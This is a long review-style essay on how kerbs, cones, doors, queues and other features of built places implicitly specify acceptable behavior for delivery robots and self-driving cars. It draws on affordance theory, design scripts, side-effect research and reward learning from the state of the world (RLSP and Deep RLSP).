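# The built environment as an implicit specification of acceptable behavior for robots and self-driving cars

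## The question, and what a built place can tell a robot

Delivery robots, hospital robots and self-driving cars work in places built for people. The kerbs, doors, signs and lane markings in these places, and the habits of the people there, carry a good deal of information about how to behave. These machines are examples of embodied AI, which means AI systems that act in the physical world through a body. The specification of such a system is whatever determines which behavior is correct for it, written down or not. Part of the specification is implicit, meaning that nobody states it to the system and the system has to infer it. How much a machine can infer from its surroundings is an open question, and the answer depends on what the machine already knows and what its designers state outright.

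Suppose a delivery robot is carrying a lunch order from a restaurant to the sixth floor of an office building. It rolls along a pavement, crosses the road at a crossing, passes a hole that workers have coned off, goes through a door into a lobby and joins a queue for the lift. It was given an address and the instruction "deliver this".

Those words leave out almost everything about acceptable conduct on the way, including who moves aside when the robot meets a person on a narrow stretch of pavement. For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent a week in each of two Seoul districts walking alongside commercial delivery robots. People consistently gave way, while the robots rarely did and instead played a car horn or a recorded request to be let past. Not everyone in the industry would defend that arrangement. Fortune (2025) quotes Burk Chun, a co-founder of the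 delivery company Serve Robotics: "Robots don't have rights to be on sidewalks, people do." Roboticists use the term social navigation for robot movement that avoids collisions and also respects people's comfort and expectations. A robot that gets through a crowd because everyone else steps aside may meet only the first requirement.

The order also leaves out where to wait at the crossing, whether the gap between two cones is open, whether the lobby door is for visitors or staff, and where the lift queue ends. A human courier would not need to be told any of this.

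### Why an omission can amount to indifference

Designers commonly tell a machine what to do through an instruction in ordinary language or through a reward function, a formula that scores the machine's actions and their results. In reinforcement learning, the machine learns by trial and error to choose the actions that bring the highest total score. Suppose the delivery robot earns 10 points on arrival and loses 0.01 points for every second on the way. The route between the cones takes 300 seconds and scores 7.0, while the route around them takes 320 seconds and scores 6.8. The reward function doesn't include the cones, so the robot drives between them, and it would do so even to save one second.

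Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, make the general argument with a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the reward counts only moving the box, the robot will probably knock over the vase. A penalty for breaking vases fixes that case, but the robot could also short-circuit a socket or damage a wall, and listing every possible disruption may not be feasible. They write that the designer should have formalized something closer to doing the task "subject to common-sense constraints on the environment", but nobody has a formula for those constraints.

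Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, describe the burden as having to specify what not to do as well as what to do. According to Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, the list of what not to do is much the longer, and people forget items on it because the world in front of them already satisfies them. (Their proposal, to learn such preferences from the state in which people have left a room, comes up later.)

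Shah and colleagues compare this with the frame problem from older, logic-based AI, and Amodei and colleagues note the resemblance in a footnote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules, that painting an object changes its color and that moving an object changes its position. From these alone, a program cannot deduce that an object painted blue and then moved to the garden is still blue, because moving it might also have changed its color. The programmer has to add "frame axioms" that state what each action leaves unchanged. M actions and N properties require almost M × N axioms, so fifty actions and two hundred properties require nearly ten thousand, most of them too obvious for anyone to mention. Logicians have more or less solved this technical version by assuming that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence that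 it doesn't.

The default assumption that things stay the same works badly as a rule for conduct. The frame problem concerns what does stay the same after an action, whereas a reward function tends to leave out what should stay the same. A robot that treats every change as bad cannot call a lift. Amodei and colleagues point out that penalizing any change from the initial state would also lead a machine to resist changes that other people make.

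Philosophers still argue about a wider version of the frame problem, which concerns relevance. When a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard, the shelf space it uncovers matters if the robot is cleaning the cupboard but hardly matters if it is making tea. Endo, Honda and Yonetani (2026), in *Commonsense-Grounded Path Planning from Abstract Instructions*, give a case closer to the delivery trip. A robot can usually cross a wet aisle, but if it is delivering a cup of coffee, it should go around. If there is no way around, it should cross rather than abandon the task. A fixed penalty for wet floors does not by itself capture these differences.

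The argument about indifference applies most exactly to a machine that takes its formula literally, which not all machines have to do. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that a robot treat its reward function as evidence about what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer wrote it for. Systems built on language models go further, because they interpret an instruction using a great deal that nobody wrote into it. Endo and colleagues built a route planner that uses a language model to judge which regions of a floor are worth a detour. In 79% of 1,350 problems set in a simulated supermarket, restaurant and hospital, the planner's routes matched the behavior the researchers had defined as right. When an instruction to a planner like this omits something, the language model fills the gap, well or badly.

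### What the surroundings supply

Some things along the robot's route constrain it much more than others. A physical barrier, such as the lobby's glass wall, stops the robot, although the robot still has to detect it. In March 2026, a Serve Robotics robot went through the glass of a Chicago bus shelter, according to the GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say*.

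An affordance is an action that an object or place makes possible for an agent with a given body. The dropped kerb at the crossing lets a wheeled robot roll down to the road. It also lets the robot stand still, but waiting there is wrong because it can block a wheelchair user. FreightWaves' *Socializing the autonomous robot* recounts that the University of Pittsburgh paused testing of Starship Technologies' robots after a student in a wheelchair said that one had trapped her in the ramp. The robots apparently stood there while they waited to cross.

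The cones around the hole are signifiers, perceivable cues to what can or should be done. A signifier may be deliberate, as the cones are, or accidental. A small robot could fit between two cones, so they stop it only if it treats the row as a boundary. Next to the hole, muddy footprints cross a strip of grass. The footprints are a trace, a feature left behind by earlier human action that nobody meant as a message. They are evidence that the grass bears weight and that people have used it to get past the hole, but weaker evidence that a 40-kilogram machine is welcome on it.

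There may be no marking at the lift, only four people standing in a line. They are following a norm, a shared expectation about what people may, must or must not do in a situation. Joining a queue at the back is also a convention, which is a norm that works because people expect each other to follow it.

### What is there, what one must know, and what someone must state

Explaining how a machine gets from a cue to the right behavior takes more than sorting cues by kind. It also helps to separate the information present in the place from the general knowledge needed to interpret it, and both of these from what somebody must state.

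| Point on the trip | Present in the place | Knowledge needed to read it | Must be stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement | Kerb, walkers, tactile paving | Blind people follow the tactile paving | The robot's legal status |
| Crossing | Signal, dropped kerb | Wheelchair users need the ramp clear | When a remote operator may take over |
| Hole | Row of cones, footprints | A row of cones closes the gaps in it | Whether the robot may leave the pavement |
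| Lobby door | Handle, notice, people passing through | What "staff only" covers | The building owner's permission |
| Lift | Call button, people in a line | Newcomers join at the back | Whether any delivery may go first |

The design researcher Donald Norman drew an earlier version of this division in *The Design of Everyday Things*, between knowledge "in the head" and knowledge "in the world". Stated matters are worth listing separately for a robot because, unlike a robot, a human courier usually arrives already knowing whom they work for and roughly where they stand with the law.

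*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing the parts separately. In simulation, the researchers gave a robot goals that would lead it to break an unwritten rule, for instance by driving through a line of cones. A safety system that only avoided obstacles prevented none of these violations. A language model that wrote rules before the robot had seen the place succeeded in 16.6% of the runs. The full system succeeded in 93.3%, using a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text, to interpret the robot's camera images along the way. When the researchers supplied the correct rules themselves, the system succeeded in 96.6%.

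The system that had only the geometry of the scene scored zero, but this is less informative than it looks, because the researchers chose situations in which avoiding obstacles is not enough. The gap between 16.6% and 93.3% is more interesting because both systems had the same guidance on how to reason about safety, but only the full system could see where it was. General knowledge did little without information about the scene.

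Endo and colleagues found that much of the difficulty can lie in getting the facts out of the place. Their planner relied on a vision-language model's descriptions of camera images. When they replaced these descriptions with the text they had used to generate the scenes, the match with the right behavior rose from 79% to 95%. One of the model's descriptions mentioned a cleaning sign but not the dry tiles under it, so the planner made a needless detour. A stronger language model did no better on that floor. Relying on general knowledge about cleaning signs, it wrongly assumed that the description had missed a film of water too thin to see, and it took a detour twice as long as necessary.

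The same problem can occur in a robot that acts without first writing a plan. A vision-language-action model turns images and a language instruction into robot movements, so whatever it has learned about cones or queues shows up only in how the robot moves.

Other matters cannot be learned by looking at a place. Pennsylvania law classifies pavement robots as "pedestrians" (Kingson, 2021, *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"*), but nothing about a Pennsylvania pavement shows this. Pavements also have no markings for how many robots may leave a depot at once. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) describes a cluster of Coco robots. The company blamed an error that made several of them reroute simultaneously as they left their station.

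Someone also has to settle precedence, meaning which signal a robot should follow when signals conflict, as when a police officer's gesture overrides a green light. In June 2026, a DoorDash delivery robot rolled into a police operation in Chandler, Arizona, and did not leave when officers ordered it to, according to ClickOnDetroit's *DoorDash robot rolls up on SWAT standoff* (2026). The company said the robot had "behaved as designed" by stopping and waiting, in a statement quoted by Natalie Moritz of the legal publisher FindLaw. Stopping is a sensible response to most surprises, but these officers wanted the robot to leave. Four years earlier, a robot in Los Angeles crossed yellow caution tape into a crime scene on human orders, as TechCrunch's *This robot crossed a line it shouldn't have because humans told it to* (2022) reports. Even if that robot had read the tape perfectly, it would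 still have needed a rule for whether the tape or the human orders took precedence.

Which column something belongs in depends on the robot. A robot with hand-written rules needs someone to specify what a cone means, while one with a vision-language model probably has that information already. Local habits are hard to place in any column. Burk Chun told Fortune that each city has its own way of walking, which a robot has to learn. Cheon and Shin saw similar differences between districts of Seoul. In the crowded central district, people walked fast and looked straight ahead, so the knee-high robots kept having near-collisions. In the district on the outskirts, people strolled and sometimes stopped to watch the robots.

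### Simon's ant and the orderly kitchen

Herbert Simon, an economist and early AI researcher, gave the underlying idea its best-known form in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969). In the chapter *The Psychology of Thinking*, he watches an ant cross a beach. The ant's path is irregular and hard to describe when drawn on paper, but its complexity comes from the surface of the beach. A machine of the same size might behave much as the ant does if it followed a few rules, such as climbing steep slopes at an angle and going around obstacles it cannot climb.

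Simon then extends the claim to people, but he counts a person's memory as part of the environment to which the person adapts. This makes the claim much less useful for robots, because a robot can't observe what a courier remembers about cones, queues and staff doors by looking at the pavement. The ground alone explains much less of a courier's path than of an ant's.

Agre and Horswill, in *Lifeworld Analysis* (1997), looked at the customs that Simon's beach lacks. They define a lifeworld as an environment described in terms of the customary ways of structuring activity in it, so a cat and a cook can share a kitchen and have different lifeworlds. One of their best examples comes from hospitals. Nobody can see whether a tongue depressor is sterile, so hospitals make sure that a wrapped one is clean and one in the bin is dirty. The wrapper is present in the place, but one has to know that it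 means "clean".

Their program Toast, a simulated short-order cook, shows how much computation such order can save. An egg in Toast passes through four states: fresh, broken, beaten and cooked. Ten eggs have 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible combinations of states, and Toast ignores nearly all of them. At each step it picks an ingredient already in progress, looks up the one action that moves it to its next state, and takes a clean tool or washes a dirty one. It keeps no plan and no record of what it has done. In one version, eggs on the counter or in the pan are in use and eggs in the refrigerator are not, so Toast can read an egg's status from its position instead of storing it.

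Agre and Horswill state the condition under which such a simplification is safe. Let s′ be a state of the full kitchen, a′ an action in it, π the simplification that keeps only what matters for the task, and a the matching action in the simplified kitchen. Then

π(a′(s′)) = a(π(s′)).

Acting and then simplifying must give the same result as simplifying and then acting. If it does, a solution for the simplified kitchen also works in the real one.

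This simplification depends on everyone following the customs. If somebody else left a half-prepared egg on the counter, Toast would carry on cooking it. The programmers also wrote the customs into Toast, so it did not have to learn from the kitchen that an egg on the counter is in use. An orderly place makes acting easier for an agent that already has the conventions, which is different from teaching the agent those conventions.

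Agre and Horswill acknowledge that people do not always use objects in customary ways. For example, someone might pry open a stuck lid with a spoon handle. They also note that public spaces, where the delivery robot spends most of its trip, have helpful signs and architectural conventions but offer fewer guarantees than private or shared spaces.

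## What an object allows and what is acceptable to do with it

People make spoons for eating, but a spoon can also pry up a lid. The word affordance, which the psychologist James J. Gibson coined in the 1960s, covers both uses. In *The Theory of Affordances* (1979), he defined the affordances of an environment as "what it offers the animal, what it provides or furnishes", whether "for good or ill".

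Gibson's main example is a seat. A surface affords sitting if it is horizontal, flat, extended, rigid and knee-high. Color and texture do not matter, and a rock ledge affords sitting as well as a couch does. The properties have to be measured relative to a body, because a child's knees are lower than an adult's. The affordance does not depend on what the animal wants, so a chair affords sitting even to somebody who would rather stand.

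Gibson believed that animals perceive affordances directly, without first working out what kind of object they are looking at. This is plausible for seats, and a robot with a depth camera and a model of its own body could check the five properties one by one. His postbox example is harder to explain this way. Gibson writes that, for people who write letters and whose community has a postal service, a postbox affords mailing a letter. Anyone can drop paper through the slot, but mailing a letter also requires collectors and sorting offices, which are out of sight. *Canonical affordances in context* (Alan Costall, 2012) recounts critics' objection that someone unfamiliar with postboxes could not discover their use just by looking at one.

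In Gibson's definition, "good or ill" means benefit or injury to the animal itself. A purse on an empty chair affords taking, and taking it would benefit the thief. Gibson says that a child begins to be socialized only when she perceives what things afford other people as well as herself, but someone can know what a purse is worth to its owner and still steal it.

### Cues, and doors that mislead

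Donald Norman brought the word "affordance" into design in 1988, in the book now called *The Design of Everyday Things*. *Affordances Theory* (Pan, 2026) quotes his definition of affordances as "the perceived and actual properties of the thing" that determine how someone could use it. Norman glossed "affords" as "is for", which does not distinguish what a chair makes possible from what its maker intended.

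Designers came to use the word "affordance" in several incompatible ways. Twenty years later, in ACM Interactions' *Signifiers, not affordances* (2008), Norman explained that he had meant only affordances that people can perceive, and he advised designers to forget affordances and provide signifiers. One of his examples of an accidental signifier is the number of people on a station platform when a traveler arrives at the last minute. If people are waiting, the train has probably not come yet, and if the platform is empty, it has probably gone. Norman adds that this cue works better in a small town than in a busy city station. The platform affords standing equally well whether it is crowded or empty, so a robot that perceived only affordances would miss the difference.

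William Gaver (1991), in *Technology Affordances*, had already separated the possible action from the information about it. In his scheme an affordance either exists or does not, and a person either has perceptual information for it or does not. Doors illustrate the combinations:

- A vertical handle on an unlocked door is a perceptible affordance. The door opens when somebody pulls it, and the handle looks like something to pull.
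- The same handle on a locked door is a false affordance, because it suggests pulling and the door will not open.
- A handle that has to be turned is partly a hidden affordance. Looking at it shows that a hand can grip it, but people may find out that it turns only by pressing down on it. Pan gives a purer case, a door concealed in a panelled wall, which anyone could walk through if they knew where it was.

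Where there is neither an affordance nor any sign of one, people usually don't try.

False affordances can cause injury. Gibson describes an adult who mistakes a closed glass door for an open doorway and walks into it. Gibson remarks that a little dirt on the glass would have prevented the accident.

An unlocked staff door with an ordinary handle counts as a perceptible affordance in Gaver's scheme. A delivery robot that classified it that way would be correct, but it might still be unacceptable for the robot to go through. Gaver deliberately leaves acceptability out. He treats culture as something that draws people's attention to some affordances rather than others, and does not make it part of the concept of an affordance.

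### Whether affordances carry norms

Costall argues that Gibson mixed up affordances in general with a special kind that artifacts have, called canonical affordances, which are the conventional uses that people share. A chair is for sitting on, even while someone is standing on it to change a light bulb. Newcomers to a culture have to find out how everyone else uses chairs, but they don't have to invent a use themselves.

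Costall doubts that anyone can tell from an object alone what is acceptable to do with it. He describes archaeology students who excavated the camping area of the Roskilde rock festival in Denmark. They dug up beer cans, condoms, a few food wrappers and a hash pipe, but nothing from which a later archaeologist could have learned about the music.

In *A Rich Landscape of Affordances* (2014), the philosophers Erik Rietveld and Julian Kiverstein argue that what an environment affords an animal depends on the animal's skills, and that humans have a wide range of affordances because they have so many skills. These include social skills. Rietveld and Rietveld, in *Affordances and Architecture*, write that a carpenter's chair affords sitting only among people who sit on chairs rather than on floors or carpets. On this view, perceiving what to do with a chair involves knowing how to take part in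 a shared practice.

*Foregrounding Sociomaterial Practice in Our Understanding of Affordances* (van Dijk and Rietveld, 2017) gives an example from a train that shows how much such a practice covers. A passenger sits in a silent carriage with a neighbor's bottle of water within reach. The bottle affords drinking, and drinking, unlike throwing the bottle out of the window, is also its canonical use. The passenger leaves it alone because it belongs to somebody else. He also types quietly and shifts his feet to make room for the person opposite, which helps keep the carriage the kind of place it is. A robot that had learned the canonical use of every object in the carriage would still need information about who owns the bottle.

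Heras-Escribano and de Pinedo (2016) argue the opposite in *Are affordances normative?*, that affordances by themselves carry no norms. They reject the view of the philosopher Anthony Chemero, who defines affordances as relations between an animal's abilities and features of its environment. People can fail at what they are able to do, so abilities seem to involve a standard of success, and Chemero concludes that affordances do too. Heras Escribano (2015) gives three replies in *Affordances. Dispositions, normativity and content*.

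Someone who sees that a ball is kickable and then miskicks it has made a mistake in acting, not in perceiving. That reply seems correct. Heras Escribano also argues that ecological psychology, the school Gibson founded, has no room for errors of perception, only for missing information, as with the clean glass door. He accepts that this is debatable, since at least one ecological psychologist has argued that some illusions persist even when the viewer moves around. The third reply, which comes from Wittgenstein, is that following a norm requires a difference between being right and merely seeming right to oneself, which only a community can supply. Solitary animals also perceive affordances, so affordances cannot be norms.

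He makes the same point more simply with a football example. A ball in front of the opponents' goal affords kicking, and normally a player there ought to shoot. But if the team has already won the league and the coach wants one particular player to finish as top scorer, the others ought to pass to him, even though the ball, the goal and the players' legs are the same.

The argument from Wittgenstein works against Chemero but has little force against Costall, who ties canonical affordances to shared practice from the start. Both sides agree that the norm comes from what a community does. They disagree about whether the norm is part of the affordance or a separate judgment about acting on the affordance. Separating the norm from the affordance seems more useful for specifying a robot's behavior, because the acceptable action can change while everything the robot can measure about the object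 stays the same. If the passenger's neighbor offers him the water, drinking it becomes acceptable, although it was just as drinkable before the offer.

Rietveld and Kiverstein probably describe experienced people better, though. A regular train passenger doesn't list everything the bottle makes possible and then cross out the improper items. Vision-language-action models may be similar in this respect, since they can produce a movement from an image without a separate list of permissions. This makes it harder to tell whether such a model has learned the norm or only a habit that usually matches it.

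### How often "chairs may be sat on" fails

Chuang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Act Properly*, measured how often an object's ordinary use is unavailable or wrong in a particular scene. To build a table of typical uses, they first had online workers list common actions for 150 classes of object. They chose three actions, sit, run and grasp, and listed the classes that normally allow each one, such as bottles for grasp and floors for both sit and run.

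Next they selected 10,000 photographs of indoor and outdoor scenes. In each one they highlighted the objects that the table listed as suitable for an action, and asked annotators to help a robot by clicking on any that were exceptions in that scene. The dataset, ADE-Affordance, sorts each action-object pair into one of seven categories. Two of these are that the action is fine and that it is never possible with that class of object. The other five are exceptions: the object has lost its function, something is physically in the way, or the action would be socially awkward, socially forbidden, or dangerous.

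| | Sit | Run | Grasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with at least one exception | 52.2% | 77.5% | 22.7% |
| Exceptions among objects whose class normally permits the action | 23.2% | 41.7% | 13.0% |
| Accuracy of the table of typical uses, averaged over the seven categories | 28.1% | 28.4% | 25.3% |
| Accuracy of the researchers' best model on the same measure | 46.1% | 45.2% | 31.0% |

If a robot extended the rule "chairs may be sat on" to everything people normally sit on, it would therefore be wrong about nearly one object in four. That figure covers floors and other surfaces too, so the error rate for chairs alone could be higher or lower.

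Only some of these exceptions are social. Chuang and colleagues give the example of a chair with a purse on it, which somebody has probably reserved. A stack of books on the seat would be a physical obstacle. Obstacles account for more of the exceptions to running than of those to sitting or grasping, so the 41.7% is not a measure of bad manners. The social exceptions are the ones a robot cannot find by checking whether an action would work, since sitting down next to somebody's purse is physically possible.

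The percentages are rough. The researchers picked photographs that contained many of the relevant objects, and most photographs had only one annotator, on a task the paper calls somewhat subjective. An approved object also counted as fine unless somebody clicked on it, so a hurried annotator would have left exceptions out.

The accuracy figures show how a rule about classes fails on exceptions. The measure gives equal weight to seven categories, which are "yes", "never" and five kinds of exception. The table of typical uses can answer only "yes" or "never", so it scores zero on the exceptions and can score at most 2/7, or 28.6%, overall. For sitting and running it came very close to this maximum, which means it got nearly all the "yes" and "never" cases right.

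The researchers' model was a neural network that passed information between neighboring objects, so a purse could affect the output for the chair beneath it. It did better than the table, but its 46.1% accuracy for sitting required the researchers to supply the correct outline and class of every object. When software had to find the objects, accuracy fell to 16.2%. Current vision-language models are far stronger than this network, and later sections describe tests of what they detect.

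The object's class was still the most useful single piece of information. When the researchers withheld it, accuracy for sitting fell from 46.1% to 34.1%, a bigger drop than for anything else they removed on its own. So "chairs may be sat on" is a good default for a robot, but it is hard to complete by adding exceptions. Exceptions for a chair that is occupied or has a purse on it still miss one with a coat over the back or wet paint. Amodei and colleagues had the same difficulty with penalties for breaking vases.

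### Instructions built into doors and roads

Designers can build a place so that people behave acceptably whether or not they understand why. They imagine who will use a thing and how, and they build these assumptions into its form. The sociologist Madeleine Akrich called the result a script in *The De-Scription of Technical Objects* (1992). In one of her cases, the makers of a solar lighting kit used non-standard plugs and fixed-length wires so that users could not tamper with the circuit. This also made the kit hard to fit into rooms that the makers had not imagined.

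Bruno Latour, a sociologist who worked with Akrich, wrote about a door closer in *Where are the missing masses, sociology of a few mundane artefacts*. A building needs openings for people, but it loses heat if they leave the door open. The owner can try to train every visitor, pay a porter, or fit a mechanism that shuts the door. The mechanism works even if visitors never think about the heating, but it can also require them to move quickly or push hard. A strong spring slams the door on anyone slow, and a closer powered by the visitor's push can make the door too hard for a small child or a frail old person to open.

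Latour came to the subject through a notice on a door in Paris one freezing February that read "The groom is on strike, for God's sake, keep the door closed". In French, a groom is a door closer as well as a hotel porter. While the closer worked, nobody needed to know that they should shut the door. Once it broke, keeping the heat in depended on visitors being able to read the notice and willing to follow it. If a robot had passed through the doorway without trouble while the closer worked, that would not have shown that it knew to shut doors.

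Latour (1999), in *Pandora's hope*, makes a similar argument about speed bumps. A sign near a school is meant to make drivers slow down for the sake of the students. A speed bump makes even selfish drivers slow down, because taking it fast may damage the car's suspension. A self-driving car programmed to avoid jolts will slow down too, without any representation of the students. But the bump gives the car no information about why it should slow down. If engineers gave the car a suspension that could absorb the bump at full speed, it would have no reason to slow down, and the students would be in as much danger as if the bump weren't there.

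Scripts like these are the most dependable way to govern behavior through the design of a place, because they require so little of the person or machine that encounters them. But they are limited to the bodies and vehicles the designer had in mind.

### The same barrier for a different body

Affordances have been defined relative to a body from the beginning. Koutamanis (2025), in *The Case for Design Affordances*, illustrates Gibson's definition with a frozen lake, which affords walking to a wolf but not to an elephant. Gaver notes that a cat door lets a cat through but not him. Gibson calls a wall a barrier specifically to "pedestrian locomotion". A delivery drone can fly over a garden wall, and a knee-high robot can drive under the arm of a parking barrier.

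Let P(b) be the set of actions that a place makes possible for a body b, and let A be the set of actions that are acceptable there. A high wall around a private garden removes "enter the garden" from P(person) for nearly everyone, so nobody has to tell passers-by that entering is also outside A. A drone can fly over the wall, so entering is in P(drone) but still outside A. The drone therefore needs separate information that it should stay out.

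A machine must use understanding to rule out actions that are physically possible for it but not acceptable, which are those in P(machine) but not in A. This set can be quite different from the set for people, and it isn't always larger. For example, an ordinary kerb keeps many small wheeled robots off the road but barely hinders a pedestrian.

Some barriers don't physically stop people. Koutamanis discusses a museum chair with a rope around it. Any adult could step over the rope, but it looks like a fence, and visitors know that a fence means they should keep out. A small robot could roll under it. If the robot's laser scanner sweeps only a flat plane at shin height, the robot won't detect the rope. The rope was put there as a message, and a section below covers this kind of signifier.

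One possible fix is for a robot to treat whatever stops a person as forbidden to itself. This is a reasonable default, and it would keep the drone out of the garden, but many obstacles don't reflect anybody's wishes. Steps at a library entrance keep out wheelchair users, whom the library presumably wants inside. A pond stops pedestrians without implying that nothing may fly over it. A drone that would not cross any hedge, ditch or fence could hardly deliver anything. To apply the rule sensibly, the robot would have to infer why each obstacle is there. Costall says that artifacts embody human intentions, but the height and material of a wall are often poor evidence of what those intentions were.

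Differences in strength and dexterity raise the same problem as differences in size. A child-resistant cap on a medicine bottle works because small children cannot push and turn it at the same time. A household robot with good enough hands can open it easily. If a four-year-old asks the robot to open the bottle, the cap no longer protects the child, so the robot needs to know why someone made the bottle hard to open.

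## Inferring preferences from the way people have left a place

Somebody designed the child-resistant cap for a purpose, but much of a household robot's surroundings came about less deliberately. The residents have pushed chairs about, left a vase on the floor and used up some of the batteries, without thinking about what a robot might conclude. Shah and colleagues argue that a robot can still learn from these traces what the residents want, and in particular what they would not want it to disturb.

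### From an intact vase to a preference

In their main example, Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to add that it shouldn't break the vase on the way. The intact vase is a trace, not a message. The argument that the robot can work out the missing instruction has three premises:

- Alice was acting in the room before the robot arrived.
- What she did there followed, at least roughly, from her preferences.
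- The robot can model how actions change the room. It knows that walking into a vase breaks it and that a broken vase does not mend itself.

The present state of the room is evidence of what Alice wants, because some preferences would probably have led her to leave it this way and others probably wouldn't.

The argument fails if any one of these is missing. If nobody has used the room yet, an intact vase shows only that the removal firm was careful. If Alice moves about at random, the state of the room doesn't reflect her preferences. And a robot with a bad model of the room will attribute to Alice things she didn't do. For example, if it doesn't know that dust settles by itself, it may conclude from a dusty vase that she likes dust.

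Some invented numbers show how strong the evidence can be. Suppose that the robot considers only two hypotheses, that the resident is careful about the vase or indifferent to it, and starts by giving them equal probability. A careful resident leaves the vase intact on 98% of trips across the room, an indifferent one on 30%. After one trip, an intact vase gives

P(careful | intact) = 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.30) ≈ 0.77.

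After five trips the two likelihoods are 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904 and 0.30⁵ ≈ 0.002, and the probability that the resident is careful rises to about 0.997. The robot can learn this much from one look at the room because the vase could have broken on any of the five trips.

A second vase stands in a far corner that nobody walks through. Careful and indifferent residents would both leave it intact with probability 1, so the robot learns nothing about whether Alice cares about it. The probability that she does stays at 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5 after any number of trips. She may even have put the vase in the corner because it was precious, but a model in which she only walks around leaves out that possibility.

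### Reward Learning by Simulating the Past

Shah and colleagues turned the argument into an algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). It represents each state s of the room as a list of features f(s), such as the number of broken vases and whether Alice is standing on a carpet. Her reward is a weighted sum of these features, r(s) = θ·f(s), and the algorithm infers the weights θ.

The algorithm connects the weights with behavior by assuming that Alice is "Boltzmann-rational", meaning that the probability that she takes an action is proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the total reward she can expect if she takes it. She chooses almost at random between actions that are about equally good, and nearly always takes an action that is much better than the rest.

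Inverse reinforcement learning, the standard technique for inferring a reward from behavior, normally uses a record of what somebody did. RLSP has only the final state, s₀. It therefore considers every sequence of T steps that could have ended in s₀ and adds up their probabilities:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ), where τ runs over all the pasts that end in s₀.

The best weights are those that make s₀ most likely. To find them, the algorithm starts from a guess and climbs in the direction of the gradient,

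∇ ln p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | s₀, θ) ∇ ln p(τ | θ).

For each possible past, the algorithm works out how the weights would have to change to make that past more likely. It then averages these changes, counting each past in proportion to its probability given the observed room and the current guess of the weights. In the vase room, pasts that end with an intact vase are more probable if broken vases lower Alice's reward, so the weight on broken vases becomes negative. The robot then acts on θ_Alice + λθ_spec, which combines the inferred weights with the reward Alice specified, where λ sets the balance between them.

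The researchers tested RLSP in small simulated rooms divided into squares. They compared it with a robot that followed the specified reward alone, one that was also penalized for any change to the features of the initial state, and one that was penalized for making states harder to reach. Krakovna and colleagues proposed this last method, called relative reachability, in 2018.

| Test | Specified reward alone | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
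|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a door without breaking the vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| The same, with a moving toy train to avoid | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Harvest apples without being told to | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Keep the train supplied with batteries, as specified | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
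| Keep the train supplied with batteries, unprompted | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Avoid a vase far from Alice's path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The robot that was penalized for changes broke the toy train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. RLSP put no weight on the train's position, because a preference about it would not have helped explain what the robot saw.

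In the apple test, the specified reward was zero. The basket had been empty when Alice started and now held two apples, so RLSP inferred that she wanted apples in the basket. In the battery tests, one of two batteries was gone and the train was still running. RLSP inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, but also that she disliked batteries, because the evidence hardly distinguishes the two. The mistake did no harm in this room, but it might in a house where a torch and a smoke alarm also need batteries.

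RLSP failed with the far-away vase when the researchers gave it Alice's exact starting position, for the reason the arithmetic suggests. It succeeded when they specified only that she might have started anywhere. Some of the pasts it then simulated began at the purple door, and the shortest route from there to Alice's goal went through the vase. In the example with invented numbers, suppose there is one chance in ten that Alice's trip took her past the vase. A careful resident then leaves it intact with probability 0.998 and an indifferent one with 0.93, so the probability of "careful" rises only from 0.5 to 0.52. A slight preference for keeping the vase intact is enough, though, if the robot can easily go around it. RLSP's success here was somewhat lucky, because it depended on simulated trips that Alice never took.

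The algorithm also needs a value for T, the length of time Alice has been acting. If the assumed T is too short, almost any preference could explain the room. If it is too long, RLSP still tends to learn correctly what to avoid, because a vase that has stayed intact for longer is better evidence of care. But it gets worse at learning what to do, because someone who picked only two apples in a hundred steps cannot have wanted apples much. So the state of a room seems to be a better guide to what a robot should leave alone than to what it should do. Shah and colleagues are unsure that a robot should take on inferred tasks, because it might harvest apples instead of doing what Alice asked.

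These tests were proofs of concept, in rooms that the researchers designed to show the method's properties. The researchers also gave RLSP a complete model of how each room worked and a short list of features that might matter, such as the number of broken vases. The list removed much of the difficulty, because the robot didn't have to identify those features itself.

### Learning the features and sampling the past

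Adding up every possible past is feasible in a small grid but not for a body with continuously moving joints. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, replaced the sum with samples, in an algorithm called Deep RLSP. One neural network learns to guess which action came just before a given state, and another guesses the state before that action. By alternating the two, the algorithm runs backward from the observed state to a plausible starting point. From there it runs forward again, choosing actions that suit its current guess at the reward, and adjusts the weights by the difference:

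change in θ ∝ (features on the backward run) − (features on the forward run).

Suppose the current guess is that Alice wants the vase broken. In the forward run, the vase gets broken. The backward run ends in a room with an intact vase, so it cannot contain a broken one, and the update lowers the reward for breaking vases. Another network learns the features by compressing and reconstructing states, so the designers no longer need to list them by hand. They also no longer need a full table of how the world works, but they do need a simulator of it.

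The researchers tried this on simulated bodies, including a simplified cheetah. From a single state in which the cheetah was balancing on its front leg, Deep RLSP learned to balance fairly well, though the cheetah sometimes fell over. AIhub's *learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) contrasts this with an earlier method that needed 750 human comparisons of video clips to teach the cheetah to run. This comparison somewhat overstates Deep RLSP's advantage, since the two skills differ and the single "state" included the speed of every joint.

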